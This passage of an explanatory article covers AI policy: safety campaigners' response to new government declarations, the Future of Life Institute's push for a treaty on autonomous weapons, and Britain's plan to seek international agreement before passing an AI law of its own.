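Safety campaigners' response to the new declarations is better evidence that they had learned something. Aguirre welcomed the leaders' words and in the same statement demanded "practical solutions". The Asilomar list had contained a single sentence against an arms race in autonomous weapons. In September the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored a forum at which ministers called for negotiations on a legally binding treaty on these weapons. In 2017 the institute had said it wanted the principles to prompt vigorous discussion.

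The new texts could also delay laws, as Metzinger thought the European guidelines had. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), even though members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. The government has a fair argument that a British law alone would have limited effect on companies in California. But while it asks AI developers in the Compact only to be quick, it used the same announcement to promise a cyber security bill under which essential services such as hospitals and power companies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face tougher fines.
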